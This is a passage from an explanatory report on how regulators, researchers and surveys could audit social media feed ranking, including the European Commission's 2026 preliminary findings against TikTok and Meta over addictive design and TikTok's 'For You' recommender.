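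They also want platforms to publish the goals that determine whether a product team has succeeded. This may be more useful than the formula, because a team judged on minutes watched has little reason to keep a satisfaction term that reduces viewing time. A company could keep one list of goals for its staff and publish another, so an auditor would need to check this disclosure too.

Publishing the results of yearly holdouts would go further, because companies would then have to show whether their changes had left people better off. Companies have occasionally published such results voluntarily, as when Meta reported on users who saw no advertisements for years and Twitter on users without a personalised feed. But a platform that chooses its own survey questions can choose ones likely to make it look good, so the auditor should set at least some of them.

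Governments can also survey users directly, without any data from the platforms. Regulators in Britain and Australia already ask people regularly about their experiences online. Moehring and colleagues cite a 2024 Harris Poll in which nearly half of Generation Z respondents regretted the invention of TikTok, X and Snapchat, while far fewer regretted that of YouTube or Netflix. But someone may be happy with their own time on an app and still wish it didn't exist because they think it's bad for society, so a survey about people's last visit would be better evidence of quality time.

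Researchers can collect the feeds themselves with browser extensions, as Milli et al. and Bouchaud et al. did on Twitter. But extensions miss what people see in phone apps, and the volunteers who install them may not be typical users. Researchers also can't assign people to a ranking that only the company can run. These audits can find large differences between feeds, but they are much less likely to detect a gain of two points from one update.

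### European action on addictive design

Regulators can demand internal documents, and the European Commission has used that power to investigate how platforms hold people's attention. *Addictive design on online platforms* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026) describes the Commission's February 2026 case against TikTok as the first enforcement action to focus on a platform's harmful design rather than on illegal content, data protection or competition. In March 2026, a US jury found Meta and YouTube liable over addictive design.

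In the February case, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the DSA through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it, and its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. The Commission said TikTok needed to change its basic design, for example by disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks and adapting the recommender.

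In July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Instagram and Facebook (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026). The fine could reach $12 billion, according to Stanciuc's *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (2026). By early September, 52 members of the European Parliament were pressing the Commission to act faster against Meta. A spokesperson replied that Meta and TikTok could still offer commitments, but that neither had proposed anything satisfactory (Eunews, 2026).

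On 6 November, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding about TikTok's ranking. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which people who watch videos about sadness, isolation or body image get more and more of them. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* explains that the Commission objects to TikTok giving viewing time more weight than people's explicit requests to see less of something. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on stated preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly.

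TikTok rejected the November finding, calling the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. None of these findings is a final decision. TikTok can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and a board of national regulators will give its opinion. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. In October 2025, the Commission also made a preliminary finding on whether TikTok gives researchers proper access to public data, as ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK* notes. That case matters for outside audits because researchers who can't get the data have to rely on volunteers.

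The Commission is enforcing a law about risks to users, so a feed could comply with it and still waste people's time. The Commission's demand to drop viewing time would remove a signal that often reflects impulse but can also show that a viewer valued a long lecture enough to finish it. Dropping the signal also wouldn't necessarily change which video ranks higher, since the quarrel in the first section outscored the repair guide even when viewing time wasn't counted.
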